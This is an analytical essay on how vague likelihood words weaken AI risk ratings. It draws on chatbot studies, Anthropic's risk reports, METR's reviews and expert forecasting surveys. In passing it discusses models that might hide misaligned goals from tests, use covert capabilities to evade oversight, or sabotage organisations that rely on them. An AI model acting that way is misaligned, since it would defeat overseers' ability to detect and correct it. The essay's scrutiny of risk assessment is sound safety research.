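The chatbots' average for "rare" was closer to the official range than people's average, but it was still 42 times the range's upper limit. The chatbots' estimates also differed by a factor of almost four, so a patient's estimate could depend on which app they used.

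These figures come from prompts that required a number. When the researchers phrased the question as a patient might, ChatGPT gave no number 94% of the time and Claude 31%. The chatbots were less likely to give a number when the condition was severe or the question sounded anxious. When the prompt required a number, severity or anxious wording significantly changed it in 33 of the 40 combinations of chatbot and word. Like people, chatbots can attach different numbers to the same word depending on how bad the outcome is.

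None of the experiments that asked models for numbers gave them an official list of ranges first. A model might follow such a list better than people do, since it can apply the list to every sentence without fatigue. But an organisation would have to supply the list and include a word for a probability of one in a thousand.

### Whether a model's words match its accuracy

A model can read "likely" as 70%, as people do, and still be right only 40% of the time when it calls its own answer "likely". Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined whether the words models use for their certainty match their accuracy in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, posted in October. They had models answer questions and describe their certainty in words, then checked which answers were correct.

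They first gave each word the average value people assign it, then tested whether higher values went with correct answers. This held to some degree in seven of eight combinations of model and question set. The exception was GPT-4o on school maths problems, where a randomly chosen correct answer had a higher value than a randomly chosen wrong one only about 41% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

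The researchers then calculated the values that best fitted the model's results. For GPT-4o on a set of science questions, "almost certain" came out at 68%, compared with 92% for people, and "very likely" at 36%, compared with 85%. These values describe how far to trust the model's answers, not how it would define the words. Some of them look unreliable. "Likely" was 0%, and "very likely", "can" and "reasonable to assume" all had exactly the same value, which suggests that the model used some of these phrases only a few times.

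The general approach is more convincing than the individual values. On the maths problems, the fitted values raised the 41% to about 60%. Duan and colleagues could calculate them because they had hundreds of questions with known answers. No such set of known outcomes exists for a disaster that has never happened, so this method can't show what probability a model's "unlikely" should stand for when it describes one.

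## Likelihood words in current assessments of AI risk

AI companies have to rate disasters that have never happened, with no past cases to check their words against. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes such ratings in a report that it expects to issue every three to six months. The first, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from February, rated four ways in which its models might contribute to a catastrophe:

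| Risk | Overall rating |
|---|---|
| Sabotage by an AI model inside an organisation that relies on it | Very low but not negligible |
| Automated research that speeds up technology dangerously fast | Very low |
| Chemical or biological weapons of known kinds | Very low but not negligible |
| New kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty |

Neither Anthropic's summary of the ratings nor its explanation of the sabotage rating gives any of these labels a number. Anthropic explained "very low but not negligible" in an earlier pilot report, but only in words. According to the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) by METR, an outside group that evaluates AI models, the label meant that the models did not pose "a significant risk" of actions that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. This explanation is as vague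 as the label, because some people would call a 1% chance of a catastrophe significant and others wouldn't.

The February report does put a number on the size of the harm. Anthropic was looking for sabotage that could make a global catastrophe much more likely, for example by 50% or more. This increase is proportional and the footnote gives no starting figure, so it could mean a rise from 2% to 3% or from 20% to 30%.

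It's also unclear how the labels relate to one another. Anthropic calls only two of the three "very low" risks "not negligible", so a reader may conclude that the third is negligible, though Anthropic doesn't say so. Below the table, Anthropic writes that all four risks "are low", so "low" includes "very low" here, much as the IPCC's "likely" includes "very likely". But six months later, Anthropic used "low" for a risk that was no longer "very low".

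### A rating of risk mixes likelihood with severity

In these reports "very low" describes a risk, so it may cover severity as well as likelihood. Two of the February risks are both labeled "very low but not negligible". If the label describes expected harm, their probabilities can be very different. For example, a catastrophe that would kill a million people and one that would kill 100 million both have an expected toll of 1,000 deaths if their probabilities are 0.1% and 0.001% respectively. If the label describes only likelihood, the two probabilities might be the same, and the second catastrophe's expected toll would then be 100 times the first's.

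Anthropic's wording in February suggests a probability, since it rates "the risk of catastrophic outcomes" that a model's misaligned actions substantially enable. A model is misaligned, roughly, when it works towards something that a well-informed person would object to. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the August edition, covers models up to mid-July and sets out a more formal argument about misalignment. According to *Anthropic Risk Report* by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, Anthropic now defines the risk as the total expected harm that remains after its safeguards. That is an amount of harm, which can't be converted into a probability without knowing how bad each outcome would be.

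The two reports also rate different events. In February, the sabotage category included innocent mistakes a model might make in high-stakes situations. Mowshowitz notes that the August category excludes honest mistakes. The February rating focused on Claude Opus 4.6, while the August one covered the more capable Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased system called Model 2. Comparing the two labels therefore doesn't show how much any single risk changed.

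Anthropic also applies the February sabotage label, "very low but not negligible", to two quantities: the risk that its systems add to the risk from other developers, and the risk from the whole industry if every developer had similar models and practices. If ten developers each posed an independent 0.1% risk of a catastrophe, the risk from all of them would be about 1% (1 − 0.999^10). In that case, the label would fit both quantities only if it covered a tenfold difference.

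### What METR agreed to

Anthropic first rated Opus 4.6's risk "very low but not negligible" in a separate sabotage report on February 11. METR reviewed a version from March and agreed with the rating, in the same words. This is useful evidence that outsiders with access to unpublished material did not find the conclusion absurd, but it doesn't show that Anthropic and METR had similar probabilities in mind. If Anthropic thought the chance of a catastrophe was 0.1% and METR thought it was 2%, a 20-fold difference, both could still accept the same wording, as Kent's colleagues all accepted "serious possibility".

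METR may have thought the risk was higher than Anthropic did, even though it agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* found "significant issues" in the reasoning behind that conclusion. METR was also "uncertain" about one of Anthropic's four main claims, that Opus 4.6 was "very unlikely" to be capable of hiding misaligned goals from the company's tests. Someone who doubts a claim like this should normally put the chance of a catastrophe higher than someone who accepts it. With a numeric estimate, METR would have had to say how much higher, whereas a label without a number can cover both views.

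Anthropic and METR also based their agreement on partly different evidence. METR wrote that it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without major incidents. Anthropic had little or none of this evidence when it first published the rating. METR also pointed out that Anthropic had not said, even roughly, how much or what kind of misbehaviour would count as a sign of dangerous goals. Without such a threshold, Anthropic and METR could see the same incident and disagree about whether it should change the rating.

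METR's reviews of the risk from automated research show how little a shared label can convey. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its "very low" rating, partly because a survey it cited provided little evidence about the overall risk. METR was criticizing the argument, and could have done so while believing that the risk was very low. In November, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, 2026) agreed with the August edition that the catastrophic risk had been "low", but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Someone who read only the rating would not learn about this disagreement.

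### When the label changes

Between February and August, Anthropic rated the misalignment risk of several models. In an April update on Claude Mythos Preview, it called the risk very low but higher than for earlier models. In the system card (the document it publishes with a new model) for Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, Anthropic wrote in June that its assessment "remains that risk is low", then corrected "low" to "very low" on June 25. Five days later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 also rated the risk "very low" but higher than before.

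| Date in 2026 | What Anthropic rated | Rating of misalignment risk |
|---|---|---|
| February | Mainly Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April | Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for earlier models |
| June, first version | Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Low |
| June 25, corrected | Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Very low |
| June 30 | Sonnet 5 | Very low, though higher than for earlier Sonnet models |
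| August | Mainly Mythos 5 and Model 2 | Low |

The risk can therefore rise while the label stays the same. If "very low" covers everything below 1%, the probability of a catastrophe could rise 90-fold, from 0.01% to 0.9%, and still be "very low". Anthropic deserves credit for adding that the risk was higher than before, but "higher" could mean a tenth higher or ten times as high.

The label can also change without a new judgment, as it did on June 25. People who read the system card before then could not easily tell whether Anthropic had raised its rating, made a mistake or used "low" loosely, as it had in February. News reports can introduce the same error. In February, Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) reported that Anthropic considered the risk "low, but not negligible", leaving out the "very". By August, Anthropic's old and new ratings differed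 only by that word.

In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic wrote that its new August rating "reflects our increased uncertainty" after recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic thought its arguments still pointed to a very low risk and chose "low" out of caution. Most readers, however, would take the change to mean that a catastrophe had become more likely. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* put this reading in its headline, and The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that the company had raised its estimate of catastrophic harm.

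The two explanations can both be right, because greater uncertainty about a small probability usually raises it. An estimate of 0.1% can be too low by much more than it can be too high. Suppose an assessor was sure that the chance of a catastrophe was 0.1%. After surprising incidents, she thinks there is a 10% chance that her analysis missed something important, in which case the chance of a catastrophe is 5%. Her overall probability is now 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5% = 0.59%, almost six times what it was, although her main analysis still gives 0.1%.

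Uncertainty doesn't always have this effect. If the assessor had come to think 0.05% and 0.15% were equally plausible, the average would still be 0.1%. Anthropic's August definition makes the change harder to interpret, because an expected harm should already account for the company's doubts. If "low" is Anthropic's best estimate of the expected harm, the estimate has gone up. If "low" is a "very low" estimate with a safety margin added, the label is higher than what Anthropic believes, and readers don't know by how much.

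Mowshowitz points out another reason the total could not have stayed "very low". Anthropic rates one part of it, the risk that someone deliberately engineers misalignment into a model, as "low". A sum of harms can't be smaller than one of its parts, so the total had to be at least "low" whatever Anthropic thought about the recent incidents.

### Multiplying words

For the misalignment risks that arise without anyone's intent, Anthropic's August argument breaks the total into types of misalignment and splits each type into three factors:

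risk = probability that it occurs × expected harm if it occurs × share of the harm that safeguards don't prevent

Mowshowitz calls this an accounting identity, which is true by definition but useful only if someone can measure the factors. Anthropic describes these factors in words. For example, it considers unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment "very unlikely" and thinks catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment is "somewhat likely to be mitigated".

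Multiplying vague words makes the result much vaguer than any of them. Suppose "low" can mean anything from 1% to 20%, and an argument multiplies several factors that are all "low":

| Number of "low" factors | Product if "low" is 1% | Product if "low" is 20% | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1% | 20% | 20 |
| Two | 0.01% | 4% | 400 |
| Three | 0.0001% | 0.8% | 8,000 |

Two readers who accept every step of the argument can therefore reach probabilities that differ by a factor of hundreds or thousands. A product of 4% is a high chance for a global catastrophe, and many people who would call a 4% chance of a late delivery "very low" would not describe a 4% chance of catastrophe that way. The label can still seem natural for the product of two "low" probabilities, because the product is smaller than either one.

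Words about safeguards can also sound more reassuring than the probabilities they stand for. People in the health surveys took "likely" to mean 72% on average. If safeguards have a 72% chance of preventing all the harm and otherwise prevent none of it, 28% of the expected harm remains. "Somewhat likely" is presumably weaker. A reader who takes it to mean 60% should expect 40% of the harm to remain, which is only a 2.5-fold reduction in risk.

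The factors also depend on each other. To multiply them correctly, the assessor needs the chance that safeguards fail given that the misalignment has occurred. Mowshowitz objects to "somewhat likely to be mitigated" for this reason. If pervasive misalignment exists undetected, Anthropic's tests have already missed it, and its other safeguards may well miss it too. Suppose such misalignment has a 5% probability and would be catastrophic unless stopped. If safeguards normally fail 20% of the time, using that rate would give a risk of 1%. But if they fail 80% of the time against misalignment that has already escaped detection, the risk is 4%.

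A similar problem arises when several arguments support one conclusion. Anthropic bases its "very unlikely" on four arguments, two of which conclude that the misalignment is "unlikely" and two that it is "somewhat unlikely". Together, the four can justify the stronger wording if they are independent. Suppose an assessor starts from even odds, and each argument alone would lower the probability to 20% for "unlikely" (odds of 0.25) or 35% for "somewhat unlikely" (odds of about 0.54). If the arguments are independent, the combined odds are 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.54 × 0.54 ≈ 0.018, or a probability of about 1.8%.

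But if the four arguments all rest on the same evidence, the probability stays at about 20%. The true figure is probably somewhere in between. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic says many of its claims would fail if the models had strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to evade Anthropic's oversight. Readers can't tell from the words "very unlikely" how much overlap between the arguments Anthropic allowed for.

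Adding small risks causes fewer problems than multiplying them, but it can still mislead. For the Opus 4.6 report, METR accepted that if each of eight routes to a catastrophe adds little risk, the total is low. That is true if "little" means 0.01%, since the total is then at most 0.08%. If it means 2%, eight independent routes give a total of about 15%.

People also find it hard to calculate with likelihood words. In the 2021 paper *Arithmetic computation with probability words and numbers*, Mandel and colleagues asked people to average and multiply sets of probabilities. People given the probabilities as words answered less accurately and less coherently than those given exact numbers.

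### The case for leaving out the numbers

The best reason to avoid numbers is that these risks are hard to measure. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that the science of loss-of-control risk is at an early stage, with no settled way to measure whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. It is hard to put a confident upper limit on the risk even for the coming months. A figure such as 0.3% could therefore suggest false precision, and people might quote it without its caveats.

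People also quote words without their caveats, as the missing "very" shows. A range such as "between 0.01% and 3%" avoids false precision but still rules out 10%, which "low" does not clearly do. If even that range is too precise for the evidence, a verbal rating isn't much easier to defend. The August report distinguishes between "somewhat unlikely", "unlikely" and "very unlikely", and an assessor who can tell these apart must have at least a rough idea of the probability.

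Anthropic also uses its ratings to reach a conclusion that depends on how large the risks are. In February it wrote that the risks were low and that, with this in mind, its work passed "a societal cost-benefit test". If a catastrophe would kill a billion people, the expected toll is 100,000 deaths at a probability of 0.01% and 10 million at 1%. "Low" could describe either probability, and a reader could easily think that the benefits outweigh the smaller toll but not the larger one. The conclusion may be correct, but outsiders can't check it without some idea of which probability Anthropic had in mind.

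A company can publish both a probability and the argument behind it. A defender of verbal ratings could say that the label matters less than the argument, which Anthropic publishes at length. Readers can see which claims the rating depends on and dispute them one by one, as METR and Mowshowitz did. A probability alone would give them less to examine, which is a good reason to publish the argument as well.

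Numbers for the overall risk would also do little to make the ratings testable. A few years without a catastrophe would fit a probability of 0.01% about as well as one of 1%. Cotra complains more broadly that companies don't make standardized claims about risk that others can clearly verify or falsify. METR criticised the Opus 4.6 report for making relatively few falsifiable predictions about which long tasks the model could complete. Such predictions are a more practical place to start, because Anthropic could put a probability on one and find out within weeks whether it was right.

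## Whether numeric ranges fix the ratings of speculative AI risks

A numeric range can only remove disagreement about what a likelihood word means. If Anthropic defined "very low" as a chance below 1%, everyone would know what the label meant, but many people could still think the rating was wrong. Most disagreement about disasters that have never happened probably has other causes.

### Four reasons why two ratings differ

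Suppose two assessors rate the risk that someone uses an AI system to attack a power grid. One calls it "unlikely" and the other calls it "possible". Any of these differences could be the reason:

| Source of the difference | Example | Does a range remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | One assessor thinks the chance is 1%, the other 20% | No |
| Event definition | One counts any blackout, the other only blackouts that last for days | No |
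| Meaning of the word | Both think the chance is 15%, but only one would call that "unlikely" | Yes, if both follow the range |
| Rounding into categories | One thinks 19%, the other 21%, and the boundary is at 20% | No |

The event definition states exactly what must happen, to what, in what period and under what conditions for the event to count as having occurred.

Because small probabilities can differ by large factors, it makes sense to measure these differences on a logarithmic scale (log10), where one unit is a factor of ten. "Spread" here means the standard deviation on that scale. With a spread of 0.3, a typical answer is about a factor of two from the average. With a spread of 1.0, it is a factor of ten away. If the four sources are independent, their variances add:

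total spread = √(belief² + event² + word² + rounding²)

Leave out event definitions and rounding for now, and suppose the meanings of likelihood words have a spread of 0.3. Assessors who know a hazard well, such as a fire in a data centre, might have a belief spread of 0.2. For a speculative risk, such as an AI system escaping human control, it might be 1.0. If everyone followed the ranges perfectly, the totals would change as follows:

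| Hazard | Total spread without ranges | Total spread with ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | √(0.2² + 0.3²) = 0.36 | 0.20 |
| Speculative | √(1.0² + 0.3²) = 1.04 | 1.00 |

The typical distance from the average falls from a factor of 2.3 to 1.6 for the familiar hazard, but only from 11 to 10 for the speculative one.

These spreads are invented, but the conclusion holds for a wide range of values. In the Illinois survey, the middle half of the answers for "almost no chance" ran from 1 to 5%, which suggests a spread of about 0.5. With that spread, numeric ranges would cut the speculative total from 1.12 to 1.00. In practice the reduction would be smaller, because many readers miss a range even when it is right next to the word.

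Belief and wording may also be correlated. An assessor who thinks a risk is high may soften the wording to avoid alarming colleagues, while one who thinks it is tiny may choose a stronger word to be safe. Their wording then hides part of their disagreement. If the correlation is −0.5, the speculative total without ranges is √(1 + 0.09 − 0.3) = 0.89, and adding ranges raises it to 1.00 because the hidden disagreement becomes visible. If worried assessors instead use more alarming words, with a correlation of 0.5, ranges lower the total from 1.18 to 1.00, which is a larger improvement than when belief and wording are unrelated.

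### How long, and how often

A range can't help much if assessors have different periods in mind. If a disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year, independently of other years, the chance of at least one in n years is 1 − 0.99^n:

| Period | Chance of at least one disaster | Official US phrase |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1% | Almost no chance |
| 5 years | 4.9% | Almost no chance |
| 75 years | 53% | Roughly even chance |

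Two analysts who hold the same belief and follow the US list exactly could therefore write "almost no chance" and "roughly even chance" if one is thinking about next year and the other about the rest of the century.

The same problem arises when people rate a risk per use instead of per year. Suppose each query to an AI model has an independent one-in-a-billion chance of leading to a serious accident. With 100 million queries a year, the yearly chance of an accident is 1 − e^(−0.1), or about 10%. With a billion queries it is about 63%, and with ten billion an accident is almost certain. An engineer who rates the risk per query and a regulator who rates it per year could therefore choose words from opposite ends of the list.

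But this calculation treats the queries as independent. If the main doubt is whether the model has a dangerous ability at all, a billion queries may be hardly riskier than a million. To convert a risk per query into a risk per year, an assessor needs to know how much of the per-query figure comes from doubt about the model's ability and how much from chance variation between queries.

### One panel, many answers

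The event definition also matters when experts answer in numbers. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a panel answered questions in May and June about disasters of different sizes. It included AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who have an unusually good record in forecasting. In the slow scenario, AI was only a capable assistant by 2030. In the rapid one, it could match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical tasks. The median experts gave these probabilities:

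| Event | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI disaster kills over 10% of humanity within five years, slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| The same, rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage | not reported | 62% | not reported |

A journalist could describe any of these seven figures as the experts' estimate of the chance of an AI disaster, yet the highest is 775 times the lowest. Likelihood words did not cause this spread, and neither did differences between groups of experts, since one panel gave all the answers.

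Superforecasters put the smaller disaster at 70%, close to the experts' 62%, while the public put it at 35%. These are medians, so they don't show how much people within each group disagreed.

The panel also forecast whether the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave this a 50% chance of happening by 2030. On June 12, just after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Forecasting Research Institute didn't count this because Anthropic had already released both models, though many people would say that a government had now restricted an AI model. Someone who had called the event "unlikely" could claim to have been right under the institute's definition but would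 have been wrong under the broader one.

Even a careful summary can easily leave out the conditions attached to a forecast. The institute reports that if the smaller disaster happens, experts think it is as likely as not to come by 2035. It then reports a one-in-four chance of such an event by 2031. If that figure also assumes that the disaster happens by 2050, the overall chance by 2031 is only about 0.62 × 25%, or 16%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, which announced the panel, had to be revised because of an error in how one survey question was framed. That question involved predicting other people's judgments, which is different from stating how probable something is.

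### Experts who already use numbers

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts about 24 AI risks without using likelihood words. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The study had three rounds between September and November 2025.

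For each risk in their own field, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm. The top level, "catastrophic", covered over a million deaths, at least $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm such as the global collapse of democracy. For 18 of the 24 risks, the experts' average estimate was at least a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years if organisations added no AI-specific safeguards. The highest average was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities.

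The 95% confidence interval for that figure, 16.9 to 26.4%, measures only how uncertain the average is, but its width can be used to estimate how much the experts differed. The interval implies a standard error of about 9.5 / 3.92 = 2.4 points. If all 120 experts who said they knew about this risk rated it, the standard deviation of their answers was roughly 2.4 × √120, or 26 points, which is larger than the average. Nobody could answer below 0%, so many experts must have given figures well under 21.5%, and some must have gone far above it.

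Saeri and colleagues report that experts disagreed most about the probability of catastrophic outcomes. The experts disagreed more about misalignment, dangerous capabilities and the concentration of power, which have no historical base rates, than about areas with precedents, such as cybercrime. This supports the assumption that experts' probability estimates vary more for speculative risks.

The experts still disagreed after seeing one another's reasoning, so simple misunderstandings are unlikely to explain all of the disagreement. But the Delphi method may have had less effect than it could have, because the survey automatically filled in people's earlier answers in later rounds, so leaving them unchanged took no effort.

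### What a "catastrophe" covers

Saeri and colleagues defined their severity levels with numbers, but the experts could still picture different events. The scale covered ten areas of harm, from deaths to privacy, and an outcome could qualify as catastrophic in any of them, so one expert might think of an engineered pandemic and another of a financial crash. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds may not be equivalent across areas. A permanent authoritarian regime, for example, might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

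The financial scale has a gap like those in Kent's chart. Saeri and colleagues first set the threshold for a catastrophe at $10 billion, but estimates suggested that some of the harms already cost more than that each year. They raised the threshold to $100 billion but left "severe" at up to $10 billion, so a $50 billion loss fits neither level.

News reports can narrow the definition further. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the research team's own summary, says that a catastrophe could involve deaths, financial losses or other harms. But Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) put the odds at one in five that AI would acquire dangerous abilities with weapons or do harm on a scale that "could kill millions". A reader would not guess that a $100 billion loss with no deaths also counted.

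The choice of threshold helps explain why other studies report much lower numbers. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasters in tournaments estimated a 0.01 to 0.35% chance of a disaster that kills around 800 million people by 2030. Their own highest figure is at least 60 times as large. The threshold can't explain the whole gap, because the studies also asked different people, and specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than superforecasters do.

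### Sceptics and worriers

An earlier tournament tested whether better arguments could bring specialists and superforecasters closer to agreement. Specialists were more pessimistic, especially about the long-term threat from AI. Participants had incentives to share their best arguments, but Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025) that neither side had materially changed the other's views after four months of discussion.

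In spring 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 who were sceptical. They spent eight weeks on the project, and the median sceptic put in 80 hours. At the end, both groups could summarise each other's arguments well, yet they still disagreed. How much they disagreed depended on the question:

| Event | Median concerned participant | Median sceptic | Ratio |
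|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% | 167 |
| Over 60% of people die within five years, before 2100 | 32% | 1% | 32 |
| AI has severe negative effects on humanity in the next thousand years | 40% | 30% | 1.3 |

The institute defined an existential catastrophe as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. One of the sceptics' main doubts was whether even an advanced AI could easily kill everyone. That doubt matters much less if a very large death toll counts as a catastrophe, and less still if the definition includes widespread misery and allows the event to take a thousand years. In a risk register, "AI catastrophe" alone could mean any of these three definitions.

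For the narrowest event, the two medians are 2.2 units apart on the logarithmic scale, so two groups of equal size would together have a spread of at least 1.1. This is close to the 1.0 assumed for a speculative risk, although the institute deliberately recruited people who disagreed. Every participant gave numbers, so printing a range beside a word could not have narrowed this gap.

The gap between the two groups' estimates may matter less for policy than its size suggests. One sceptic argued that a 1% chance of most of humanity dying calls for the same response as a 25% chance. But the sceptics' estimate on the narrowest question was 0.12%, so a threshold for action would have to be lower than that for both groups' estimates to exceed it. A matrix whose lowest row is "under 5%" could not show that the sceptics' estimate had crossed such a threshold.

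### Where the boundaries fall

If an organisation does use ranges, their widths decide which differences it can see. Many risk matrices divide the scale from 0 to 100% into equal steps. The EU's scale for side effects mostly uses tenfold steps instead:

| Chance | Row with equal steps | Row with tenfold steps |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 to 60% | 10 to 100% |
| 5% | 0 to 20% | 1 to 10% |
| 0.5% | 0 to 20% | 0.1 to 1% |
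| 0.05% | 0 to 20% | 0.01 to 0.1% |

Ranges that increase in tenfold steps are better for rare disasters, but any boundary separates people who almost agree. If one row covers 1% to 10%, two assessors who estimate 0.9% and 1.1% choose different rows, while two who estimate 1.1% and 9% choose the same one.

How often this happens depends on the spread of beliefs. Suppose the beliefs follow a bell curve on the logarithmic scale and two assessors each choose a tenfold row. This is the chance that they choose the same one:

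| Spread of beliefs | Beliefs centred in the middle of a row | Beliefs centred on a boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (familiar hazard) | 98% | 50% |
| 1.0 (speculative risk) | 27% | 27% |

An organisation can prevent most mismatches over the familiar hazard by letting people choose "about 1%" when their estimate is close to a boundary, but two assessors will usually disagree about the speculative risk wherever the boundaries are.

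Saeri and colleagues report how many risks reach a 10% chance of catastrophe, but warn that small changes to the definitions on their scale could move a risk across that line. For false or misleading information, the average chance was 12.8%, with an interval from 8.9 to 18.1%, which includes 10%. They also suggest that many risk frameworks would treat a 10% chance over five years as intolerable. Spread evenly, that is about 2.1% a year, so a matrix that rates yearly likelihood and has a row for 1 to 10% would place it near the bottom of that row.

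How a team combines its members' estimates can also move a risk to another row. The ordinary average of 20% and 0.12% is about 10%, while their geometric mean, the square root of their product, is about 1.5%. Two organisations with the same answers could therefore publish figures that differ by a factor of six. The ordinary average gives more weight to whoever is most worried, which is appropriate if that person may be right and the decision depends on expected losses. The geometric mean treats a factor of ten in either direction equally. Samotsvety (2024), a group of forecasters, used the geometric mean to estimate the chance of a third world war.

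### Bands with reference examples

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, propose a method based on those that engineers use for nuclear plants and spacecraft. Assessors choose from nine likelihood levels, most of which are a factor of ten wide, and six levels of harm. Event definitions often leave out the period, but here assessors state one for the whole assessment, such as one year or five years, before anyone chooses a number.

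Few people have a feel for the difference between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000, so each likelihood level comes with everyday examples, such as rare poker hands. An assessor can then ask whether an AI disaster seems more or less probable than being dealt a royal flush. This is a sensible way to help people with small probabilities, but several of the examples are in the wrong level:

| Example | Level where it appears | Actual chance |
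|---|---|---|
| Seven heads in a row | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 128 |
| Double six three times in a row | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 46,656 |
| Straight flush in five cards | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 72,000 |
| Four of a kind in five cards | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 4,200 |

An assessor who relied on the double sixes would be wrong by a factor of at least 46. The examples also mix chances per attempt, such as winning with one lottery ticket, with chances per year, such as a given person being struck by lightning. The assessor is supposed to rate an outcome over the whole period of the assessment, so a chance per attempt is a poor comparison unless the number of attempts is clear. The scale also has no level for chances between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a trillion, which leaves out the one-in-a-billion query.

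These faults are easy to correct. A harder problem is that reference examples show what 1 in 10,000 means but give assessors no reason to think it is the right probability for an AI disaster.

When members of a team disagree, Wisakanto and colleagues want them to compare their assumptions and then adopt the highest well-justified estimate. This guards against a group dismissing a warning, but it also makes larger teams tend to report higher risks. If five people's beliefs have a spread of 1.0, the highest is on average about 15 times the typical belief. With a spread of 0.2, it is only 1.7 times as high. The rule therefore raises estimates of speculative risks, where beliefs vary more, much more than estimates of familiar ones, even in the same matrix.

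Risk specialists who reviewed the method particularly liked how it divides up complex scenarios, but asked for exercises to calibrate assessors beforehand. Wisakanto and colleagues leave the question of how consistent the assessments are to future studies. A useful test would give half the assessors the levels with numbers and half the levels with words alone, then compare their choices for both familiar and speculative risks.

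### Breaking a risk into steps

Instead of rating a whole disaster at once, an assessor can estimate each step that leads to it. Wisakanto and colleagues give a simple version:

P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

Suppose one assessor estimates 50%, 10% and 20% for the three steps, which gives a 1% chance of harm. A colleague agrees about the first two steps but puts the last at 2%, which gives 0.1%. They then know they disagree only about whether misuse would succeed, and they can look for evidence on that. A matrix with printed ranges would have shown only that they chose different rows.

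Splitting an estimate into steps can reduce the overall spread, but only if people can judge the steps much more reliably than the whole. If three steps each have an independent spread of 0.3, their product has a spread of 0.3 × √3 = 0.52, about half the 1.0 for a direct guess. If each step has a spread of 0.6, the product's is 1.04, which is no improvement. But someone who is optimistic about one step may well be optimistic about all of them, in which case the spreads add up and three steps at 0.3 give 0.9.

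More elaborate causal models, such as Bayesian networks, can represent steps that influence several outcomes. For example, an undetected flaw in a model might make both misuse and the failure of a safeguard more likely. Assessors have to give a probability for each combination of conditions. This shows where they disagree, but it also multiplies the number of guesses they have to make.

Every such model covers only the causes of disaster that somebody has thought of. Samotsvety's forecasters tried to list everything that could plausibly go wrong, yet they still rated their catch-all category for surprises among the most probable sources of catastrophe. They worried that probabilities become unreliable when the list is missing the right categories.

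A summary rating can understate even the risk from known scenarios. In the method of Wisakanto and colleagues, the summary shows the highest risk level among the scenarios in a group. If ten independent scenarios each have a 1% chance, the chance that at least one happens is about 10%, but the summary still shows the risk level for a 1% chance.

### Evidence for, evidence against and ignorance

Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, argues that a single probability is the wrong tool for risks about which people know very little. Lohn, who works at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research group, illustrates this with a six-sided die. You have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank, so between one and four sides have a star. Lohn calls the degree to which the evidence supports rolling a star Belief, which is 1/6, and the degree to which the evidence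 doesn't rule it out Plausibility, which is 4/6.

For an AI catastrophe, an expert would divide 100% among certainty that it will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N) and ignorance (I). Then:

- Belief = C;
- Plausibility = C + I;
- probability = C / (C + N).

The same probability can describe very different states of knowledge:

| Expert | C | N | I | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
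| Sees no important gaps in the evidence | 25% | 75% | 0% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Knows almost nothing | 0.1% | 0.3% | 99.6% | 0.1% | 99.7% | 25% |

An official who hears "25%" from both experts can't tell that one has weighed plenty of evidence and the other hardly any. Lohn points out that the sceptics and the concerned participants from 2023 might agree on the strength of the evidence for a catastrophe. They could still give probabilities 250 times apart because they disagree about the evidence against it and about how much they don't know.

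But for the second expert, the probability depends on a ratio of two tiny numbers. If C rises from 0.1% to 0.3%, the probability doubles from 25% to 50%, even though the expert still knows almost nothing. People probably can't judge such small amounts of certainty consistently.

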